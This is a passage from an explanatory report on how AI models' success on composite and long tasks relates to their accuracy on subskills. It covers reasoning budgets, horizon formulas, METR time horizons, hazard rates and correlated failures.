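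The gap had at least two causes. Some models made more mistakes on the first problem when a second one followed it, often by overlooking a detail such as "per month". Models also made more mistakes on the second problem, even after solving the first correctly, mostly because they had to use the earlier answer. When the first problem was present but irrelevant, accuracy on the second hardly changed. Models having memorised the test questions was an unlikely cause, because most did about as well on the altered second problems as on the originals.

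These models are now obsolete, but later tests have found shortfalls even when the problems have nothing to do with each other.

### Pairs of unrelated problems

In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) randomly paired 500 competition problems, with the two problems in each pair drawn from different branches of mathematics, and put each pair in one prompt. They calculated the product separately for each of the 250 pairs, which avoids the problem with averages.

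The researchers' score divides the average error in the predicted log accuracy by the average size of the prediction. A perfect match scores 0. At a score of 1, a typical pair with a predicted success rate of 50% would have an actual rate of 25% or 100%. The 11 models' scores ranged from 0.49 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 2.37 for a small DeepSeek model, and six were above 1. Random error inflates these scores somewhat, because the researchers estimated each rate from only eight attempts.

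Unlike the score, success rates on the same pairs show whether models did better or worse than the product. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 86.8% on the separate problems, so the product model predicts about 75% for pairs. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, the model got both answers right in 2.4% of single attempts. Given eight attempts at each pair, it got both right at least once on 15.2% of pairs.

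Such a large drop probably has causes other than the difficulty of solving two problems. In the experiments with repeated attempts, both answers had to fit within a single limit of 10,240 tokens, and the prompts lacked the chat format that the models normally use. A program also had to find both answers in the output, so a model that solved both problems but reported the answers in the wrong form would have failed.

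### The shared reasoning budget

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested whether each task stays as easy when other tasks share the prompt. For each model, they selected tasks it had solved in all three separate attempts, then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these in one prompt. They measured baseline accuracy on new attempts, which matters because a task that a model solves only 80% of the time still passes a three-attempt filter about half the time.

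Accuracy per question fell for every model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions in a prompt. The researchers scored each question separately and did not report how often all ten answers were right. If Opus 5 answered almost every question correctly when given one at a time, a 7-point loss would leave it at about 93% per question. If errors were also independent, it would get all ten right about 48% of the time.

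The loss was much smaller when the groups were six questions drawn at random from the whole test, including questions the models often got wrong. Opus 5 fell from 89.5% to 88.7%, or about nine answers in 980. The eight models lost 10.5 points on average, and the one with the largest loss fell from 49.1% to 23.6%.

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to an implicit reasoning budget. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and with more tasks in a prompt it writes less about each. To measure this, they labelled the tasks and told the models to state a task's label whenever they turned to it. In a typical case, the reasoning per task was proportional to the number of tasks raised to the power −0.54. With ten tasks, each received about 29% of the reasoning it received alone. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so lack of space does not explain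 the reduction.

Models cut their reasoning by about the same share on easy and hard tasks, but accuracy fell more on the hard ones. A simple question may need only a fifth of the thinking a model normally gives it, while a difficult one may need nearly all of it. Tasks that fail in groups are called "fragile". A given model tended to have the same fragile tasks at every group size (a correlation of 0.81), but fragile tasks mostly differed between models (0.24).

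To test the explanation, the researchers gave models one task at a time and cut off the reasoning at the length it had reached when tasks were grouped. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, though more steeply, probably because cutting off reasoning abruptly hurts accuracy more than planning a short solution. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on examples in which the reasoning for a pair was about as long as the combined reasoning for its two problems. This reduced the deviation from the product of the separate accuracies by 71% in one model and 35% in another.

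Shorter reasoning is therefore a plausible cause, but not the only influence. Models from three successive training stages of the open model OLMo 3 7B shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the model from the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy. The explanation is less certain for Opus 5, because Li and colleagues could not measure how it divided its reasoning, and its total output per question fell by only 18% in groups of six. They also do not know why models shorten their reasoning.

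They used the effect to save computation. They put robust tasks in large groups and fragile ones in small groups or alone, aiming to lose no more than half a percentage point of accuracy. The table compares this grouping with random groups of six. It shows changes relative to solving each task alone, averaged over the models tested.

| Test | Accuracy change in random groups of six | Accuracy change with grouping by fragility | Tokens saved with grouping by fragility |
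|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | −10.5 points | +0.2 | 33% |
| MMLU-Redux (many subjects) | −7.5 | −0.2 | 52% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | −5.7 | −0.2 | 10% |
| Integrals | −2.5 | −0.3 | 15% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −2.3 | −0.4 | 51% |
| OneWordQA (simple facts) | +1.9 | +1.8 | 74% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | +2.4 | +3.1 | 68% |

The average saving was 43%, excluding AIME, a harder mathematics competition where almost every task had to be run alone. For Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond, the method saved 24% of tokens and lost 0.4 points. But these figures depend on first testing every task many times, alone and in groups. A simple predictor based on the wording of new tasks saved 31% on average, but for Opus 5 it saved almost nothing and lost 2 points.

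On the two easiest tests, most models did better when questions were grouped in one prompt. The separate accuracies therefore understate what these models can do, and success on a whole prompt could exceed the product of those accuracies. Li and colleagues suggest that models overthink simple questions asked one at a time. The OneWordQA averages leave out one model whose score fell from 81.5% to 28.6%, largely because it stopped following the answer format. A researcher who looked only at the scores could have mistaken this drop for a severe failure to combine skills.

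### When a model already has the intermediate answers

A limited reasoning budget does not easily explain failures that persist when a model is given most of the work. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a strong model divide 354 mathematics problems into intermediate goals, or milestones. They tested six other models on each milestone separately. They also tested these models on the whole problem with no help, with the list of milestones, and with the milestones and all their answers.

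On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every milestone at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem at any level of help. Wang and colleagues call this the composition gap, and it was the largest of their five failure categories for all six models.

The researchers had picked problems on which an earlier model showed this kind of failure, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it happens on ordinary problems. Grading errors also account for part of the gap, and removing the suspected errors left 24–37%. The researchers then gave another small model 18 cases that they had judged to be genuine failures to combine steps, along with all the milestone answers. It solved 16 at least once.

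In the one clear case that remained, that small model solved both milestones of a problem in all eight attempts, but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem after receiving both answers. A different model succeeded in six of eight attempts with the same help. The small model may still have failed because of an ordinary subskill that nobody had measured. The researchers never tested the final step separately, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem, and some of the milestone lists left out a necessary step.

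Separate tests also miss planning. On 35 problems from MATH-500, giving the model a list of the right milestones, without their answers, raised the success rate per attempt from 10.0% to 37.9%. A list from a different problem lowered it slightly, from 10.0% to 7.9%. Multiplying the success rates on the milestones assumes that the model can already identify which milestones to aim for.

### What a shortfall does to the predicted curve

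How the shortfall affects a capability curve depends on whether it changes as models improve. If combining skills succeeds a constant 80% of the time, accuracy on the task is always 0.8 times the product of the subskill accuracies. It therefore levels off at 80% and never reaches 90%, the top of the 10–90 window, however good the subskills become.

If each subskill instead becomes less reliable inside the task, its error ε grows to some multiple gε, and

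P = (1 − gε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ngε)

Doubling each subskill's error therefore has about the same effect as doubling the number of subskills. Under a power law, either change delays the rise in composite accuracy without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis.

The rise becomes steeper if the extra errors from combining subskills disappear as models improve. Suppose a task needs ten subskills, and the error rate on each, tested separately, falls from 5% to 1%. The product model predicts that success on the task will rise from 60% to 90%. If combining the subskills quadruples each error rate throughout, success rises from 11% to 66%. If it quadruples them at first but has no effect by the end, success rises from 11% to 90%. Tests of the separate subskills would show the same steady improvement in all three cases.

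Some evidence supports the third case. The more expensive models tested by Hosseini and colleagues had smaller gaps, and the compositionality gap in the Llama 3 family also shrank as models grew, up to 70 billion parameters. If this case holds, a forecast from separate accuracies would put the onset too early and make the later rise too gradual.

Training can also widen the gap between composite accuracy and the product of separate accuracies. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on single school problems, its accuracy on chained pairs improved for the first 100 steps but had dropped by step 400. Its accuracy on single problems kept rising, so the decline did not show in the separate scores.

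## Long chains of steps: error rates, half-lives and time horizons

An AI agent is a model that works on a task by taking one action after another, such as reading a file, editing it and running a test. A long task may take hundreds of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If every step has to succeed, the product model applies. It gives the success rate for a task of a given length, but researchers who study agents usually choose a success rate, such as 50%, and ask how long a task can be before the agent falls below it.

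### The horizon formula

Under the product model's assumptions, a task with H steps that each succeed with probability p has a success rate of p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln s / ln p

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H the horizon length.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 80% success | Steps completed with 99% success |
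|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% adds about 35 steps to the horizon, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.03 steps.

Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If the 50% horizon doubles repeatedly from 1 step to 32, step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. A test of single steps would show shrinking gains of 21, 13, 8, 4 and 2 percentage points, even though the horizon doubles each time.

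The later gains are small only in percentage points. The formula doesn't show how hard it is to keep halving the error rate, and in the earlier power-law example with an exponent of 0.3, each halving takes about ten times the resources.

The same arithmetic can also support pessimism. Sinha and colleagues' assumptions resemble those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, each based on the ones before.)

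### A long task with the plan supplied

An agent can fail at a long task because it plans badly or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second cause with a simple exercise. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and had no decisions to make.

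The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, this would have taken 69 turns. Reaching 50% at turn 15 corresponds to a constant accuracy of only about 95.5%.

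Larger models lasted for more steps in both families, even though most of the models were about equally good at the first step. The product model can explain part of this, because small differences near 100% are hard to see in a short test. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has a horizon ten times as long as one with 99% accuracy, but both could get a perfect score on a test of 100 single steps, with chances of 90% and 37% respectively. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each family.

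### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the exercise went on, so a constant error rate did not fit the results. The growing length of the conversation could have caused this, or the models could have been reacting to their own mistakes. To separate the two possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors.

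With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length accounted for some of the decline. Larger models declined less, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and increasing model size did not prevent this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to produce a likely continuation of a text, and another error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors.

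Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that failures are independent, but it can't shorten the horizon in this experiment, which depends on when the first mistake happens. Until then, the history contains no mistakes. However, self-conditioning can make the product of average step accuracies underestimate the chance of an error-free run. Suppose a model gets a step right 99% of the time after a clean history and 80% of the time after any earlier error. It completes 50 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time. But its average accuracy falls to about 92% by the fiftieth step, and multiplying the 50 averages gives an estimate of only 8%. Self-conditioning does harm performance in tasks where a few mistakes can be tolerated or repaired, because one mistake makes others more likely.

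Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern, or it may have helped that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Removing the history also helped models that didn't reason in writing. Asking those models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

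Written reasoning also let models handle many more steps within a single turn. The researchers measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about 1 trillion) managed no more than six. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, xAI's Grok 4 384, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the horizon formula, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. The task isn't strictly a chain, since a model can add up groups of numbers separately and then combine the totals. These 2025 models are also now obsolete.

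### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks don't divide into countable steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Each agent attempts a large collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, normally six times per task. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates success rate to the logarithm of the time a human expert needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%.

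A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could work on them at the same time. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task's horizon differently, as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. They also point out that the same model completes longer tasks with better software around it, so a time horizon describes the model and its software together.

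In METR's original 2025 study, the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and GPT-5 later reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low.

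The latest estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the collection contains few very long tasks and many of those have only estimated human times. The current collection already had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do when METR (2026) introduced it in January. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

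METR published new results in November 2026. The title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The same article puts the doubling time in the original plot at four months, not seven.

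The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), accounts for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in these times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much progress they represent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

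### A constant hazard rate

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results resemble radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. Here a minute is a minute of human working time. The success rate on a task of length t is then

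S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon, or half-life. This is the product model with minutes in place of steps. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Nobody has to decide where one subtask ends and the next begins, because six 10-minute subtasks together have the same success rate as one 60-minute task.

The formula predicts how much shorter a task must be for a model to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a quarter of its 50% horizon, and Ord considered this close enough to the prediction given the noise. The formula also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at the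 same pace. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, every horizon doubles in that time.

Human performance did not fit a constant hazard rate as well. The people in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. That model would therefore imply a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives the implied rate as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for 6 hours.) Perhaps people are better at correcting mistakes. Ord also suggested a statistical explanation, that the human curve combines people of different ability. He added in a footnote that differences in difficulty between tasks could distort the curves for AI agents in the same way.

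### Hazard rates that seem to decline

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton tested the idea with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall length of the curve and k describes how the hazard rate changes. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI model. Most were about 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout, but k had hardly changed over the years.

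This persuaded Ord that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. A formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but noise alone would not have put k below 1 for every model. The table shows what this implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Declining hazard rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
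| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Later measurements agree better with the second column. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report from May 2026 gave the best public models a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, a ratio of one eighth. A constant hazard rate predicts a ratio of about one third. The 50% horizon is uncertain enough to allow this, since a value of 5 hours would predict an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. But across the models that Metavert lists, the 50% horizon is 4 to 10 times as long as the 80% horizon, rather than 3 times.

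The data provide little evidence about very high reliability, such as the level of around 99% that many uses of AI agents would need. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long.

### How mixing tasks produces the same curve

METR's curve compares different tasks, so its hazard rate may fall with task length because the long tasks an agent completes are the easier ones. The fall doesn't show that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. It fails 28% of one-hour tasks. Of the tasks it could complete at a length of 10 hours, it would fail only 7% if they were an hour longer, because nearly all of them are the easier kind. The hazard rate appears to fall by three quarters, although it is constant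 within each task.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned this possibility into a theorem. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Zhao proved that if β is at most 1, some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates produces exactly this curve. A mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates can produce it too. In Zhao's model, where every task has the same basic hazard pattern scaled up or down by its difficulty, any k of at least β can fit. The curve therefore sets a lower limit on k but no upper limit.

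The condition on β holds whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's May report, it was one eighth. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate but varied in difficulty, a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, close to the 0.6 that had seemed to show a declining hazard rate.

METR's data contain such differences between tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had the same constant hazard rate, six attempts would all end the same way on only 3–7% of them.

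Repeated attempts at the same task give information about k that the curve does not. For a given curve, a higher k means that tasks of the same length must differ more in difficulty, so an agent that succeeds at a task once is more likely to succeed at it again. With β at 0.8 and a task length equal to the 50% horizon, both of two attempts succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if it is 1, and 43% if it is 2.

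Zhao applied this method to two sets of METR's published results and found no clear evidence of a declining hazard rate for any model. Zhao did find signs of a rising hazard rate when comparing only attempts made at different times, to avoid shared technical faults. These signs appeared for all five leading models in the older data and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer data. When Zhao used all attempts in the newer data but kept only tasks with measured human times, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise.

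### The same steps in a longer task

All these estimates of k rely on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as easy as the same work set as a separate task. The horizon formula also relies on this assumption if the step accuracy is estimated from short tasks.

Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, using Qwen3-8B, an open model that reasoned in writing. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. All values stayed between 0 and 9. Each of 100 problems came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model attempted each version eight times.

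It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. Of the 100 problems, it did better on 65 in the short version and on 17 in the long one. If step accuracy had been the same at both lengths, the product model would have predicted at least 76% of the long runs to get all 48 steps right, but only 72% were still correct after step 24.

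The effect appeared in all four of Zhao's preregistered experiments. Three used Qwen3-8B and showed differences of 9.5 to 15.5 percentage points. In the fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

With Qwen3-8B, most of the difference came from the longer lists of coefficients, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. With gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect. The longer lists may have made the right entry harder to find, or led to longer reasoning with more room for mistakes. A reduced reasoning budget is a less likely cause here, because Qwen3-8B wrote more per step in the longer task, though it could explain failures on groups of unrelated questions.

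On at least some problems, errors also built up faster in the second half of the long task, which is the opposite of a declining hazard rate. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct number after step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to its level on the short version. An agent could restart this way only if something had verified the intermediate result.

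### What checkpoints would add

METR's results record only whether an agent completed a task, so we usually can't tell from them whether the beginning of a long task is harder than a short task with the same number of steps. Suppose a model completes 87% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks. The 40% could mean that it gets through the first half of a long task 87% of the time and then completes the second half in 46% of those runs. It could also mean that it gets through the first half 72% of the time and completes the second half in 56% of those runs.

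Zhao proved that this problem is general. As long as success falls with length on every task, some model in which the prefix assumption holds will reproduce the final results exactly, however many times the agent repeats each task, so no statistical method can detect from those results that the assumption is false. A higher success rate on a longer task than on a shorter one would refute the assumption, as would certain patterns across repeated attempts. But when length makes the early steps harder, the agent fails more often on longer tasks, which looks like an ordinary decline.

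A checkpoint solves the problem by recording whether the work is still correct at a fixed point, such as step 24. Researchers can then compare that result between short and long tasks that start the same way. The test is strongest when the same task is run at both lengths, but this is not essential. Zhao repeatedly split the problems from two of the experiments at random, using half at each length. A test at the 5% level still detected the effect in every split for one experiment and in 76% of splits for the other.

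How far Zhao's result applies to agents is uncertain, because the experiments used two open models and one family of arithmetic problems, with no tools or actions. A programming task that takes a person eight hours doesn't normally begin with a complete four-hour task, so even defining a first part that the two tasks share would be difficult. Whether tasks that take people longer also have harder first steps for agents has not yet been measured.

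## Correlated subskills and uneven task difficulty

The product model treats failures at different subskills as independent, but researchers often find that AI models' abilities are correlated. "Correlated" can describe three situations, and each affects the product model differently.

*Common progress* means that subskill rates rise together as models improve. If every rate rises from 80% in one model to 95% in the next, the new model's success rate on the composite task is still the product of its subskill rates.

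*Coinciding failures* are failures at several subskills in the same attempt, which may happen when a model misreads its instructions. Multiplying the subskill success rates then gives the wrong overall success rate, even for a single task.

*Uneven difficulty* matters when a score averages over many tasks. As in the earlier two-question example, multiplying average rates can then give the wrong score even if the product model is exact for each task.

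### The limits under any dependence

If failures can coincide, the subskill rates no longer determine the success rate P. They only restrict it to a range:

max(0, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(s₁, …, sₙ)

These are the limits from *Odds Law*, written with success rates instead of errors. For ten subskills at 90%, P can be anything from 0 to 90%, and it is 35% if the subskills are independent. P is 0 if every attempt fails at exactly one subskill, with each of the ten failing equally often. P is 90% if one attempt in ten fails at every subskill and the other nine succeed at every one.

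The range shrinks as the subskills improve. With ten subskills at 99%, P lies between 90% and 99%, and independence gives 90.4%.

For two subskills with the same rate s, the effect of dependence has a simple formula:

P = s² + φs(1 − s)

Here φ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With φ at 0.2, P is 2.8 times the product when s is 10%, 1.2 times when s is 50%, and 1.02 times when s is 90%. At low rates, two successes rarely coincide by chance, so even a weak correlation raises P by a large factor. At high rates, they usually coincide even without correlation. If success at one subskill makes success at the other less likely, φ is negative and P falls below the product, which could happen when two problems share a limited reasoning budget.

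When steps are dependent, the task's success rate can still be written as a product. Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, multiplies the success rate on the first step by the rate on the second step among attempts that got the first one right, and so on. This product is exact for any task made of necessary steps. If all ten subskills always fail together, for example, it is 90% × 100% × … × 100%, or 90%. But testing each subskill separately does not measure these conditional rates. Choosing problems from different subjects does not guarantee independence either, according to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* A single response to two problems can break off early and lose both answers.

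### A test with easy and hard items

Suppose a model takes a test with equal numbers of easy and hard items, and each item needs ten subskills. Every subskill works 99% of the time on easy items and 81% on hard ones, and failures on any given item are independent. Each subskill averages 90%, so multiplying the averages predicts 35% success. But the model succeeds on 90% of easy items and 12% of hard ones, or 51% overall. The prediction is too low because the model scores 56 points above it on easy items and only 23 points below it on hard ones.

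To see how this affects a capability curve, suppose the odds of success on each subskill grow in proportion to training compute, as in the earlier logistic example. The odds are always 23 times as high on easy items as on hard ones. The table sets compute to 1 where the success rates are 99% on easy items and 81% on hard ones. Its last column describes a test made up entirely of medium items, whose log odds are midway between those of easy and hard items.

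| Training compute | Average rate per subskill | Product of the average rates | Success on the mixed test | Success on the medium test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 54% | 0.2% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1/4 | 74% | 5% | 34% | 17% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 51% | 62% |
| 4 | 97% | 75% | 77% | 89% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 93% | 97% |

The mixed test's curve starts rising earlier because the model can do some easy items while it still fails nearly all the others. It then rises more gently because the hard items need 23 times as much compute as the easy ones to reach the same success rate. Going from 10% to 90% success takes about 190 times as much compute on the mixed test and 24 times as much on the medium test. Each item on the mixed test still goes from 10% to 90% with 24 times as much compute, so a benchmark's curve can be gradual even when the curves for single tasks are much steeper.

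Subskill failures that tend to occur together can produce the same 51%. Suppose all the items are equally hard, but every subskill has a 99% chance of success in half of all attempts and an 81% chance in the other half. One attempt per item can't distinguish this case from the mixed test, but repeated attempts can. Two attempts at the same item have the same result 81% of the time on the mixed test, but only 50% of the time in this case.

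### Common factors behind benchmark scores

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, using 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared.

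This is evidence of common progress. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every score, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real drop.

Other studies find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. According to Zhu, Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found a similar share, 72%, on an older leaderboard. The average correlation between benchmarks on that leaderboard fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for model size.

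A single factor doesn't capture all the variation in benchmark scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounted for 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks, yet scores on a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge correlated at only 0.04. Zhu found that several factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark better than a single average score did, but the advantage was small, and the single average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

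In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) had already used common factors to predict performance. They reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few weighted sums, then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance on another task from these sums. The method requires nearly complete data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that fewer than 5% of the scores were missing in Ruan and colleagues' data, compared with 77% in its own larger collection.

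These studies compare overall scores, so they don't test whether failures coincide within an attempt. They support the claim that subskills improve together, which is necessary for the product model's steepest curves, but they don't show that subskills are equally good at any given time. In the earlier example of ten logistic subskills with halfway points 2 logits apart, every subskill would rank a series of models in the same order, so the rank correlations would be perfect. Yet the composite task's curve was only slightly steeper than that of a single subskill.

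### Failures within one attempt

Tests that score several requirements in the same response give more direct evidence. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with up to twelve constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked each constraint. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

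Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all the constraints is roughly the product of the separate rates. But at an average of 41% per constraint, the product for eight constraints is only 0.08%, about a seventieth of the measured rate. Much of this gap probably comes from averaging over very unequal models. If three of the 15 models met each constraint 85% of the time and the other twelve did so 30% of the time, the average would be 41%, and independent failures would give 5.5% success on all eight. Differences between models thus have the same effect as differences in difficulty between tasks.

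To measure dependence without this distortion, Vasileva calculated φ separately for each model and compared only responses with the same number of constraints. φ averaged 0.067 over 601 pairs of constraints, and more than half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The remaining dependence came mostly from shared features of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number.

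Even such a weak correlation can matter when success requires meeting eight constraints. If φ were 0.067 for every pair of constraints and the chance of meeting a constraint varied between prompts according to a beta distribution (a standard choice for varying probabilities), the success rate on all eight would be about 0.5%, six times the product of the individual success rates.

Vasileva also took the median over models for each pair, which can hide a few models whose failures coincide strongly. Across all prompt lengths, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of constraints but met every constraint in only 12.4% of prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of constraints but met every constraint in 39.4% of prompts, so its failures were concentrated in fewer responses. It often left out the tags that mark the final answer, so the program also checked its reasoning, which could have broken many constraints at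 once.

Failures also overlap when several AI agents work together. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) divides collaboration into four stages and finds that 67% of failed runs had failures in at least two stages. On average, each stage failed in 55% of the failed runs. If the stages had failed independently at that rate, about 9% of the failed runs would have had failures in all four, but 22% did.

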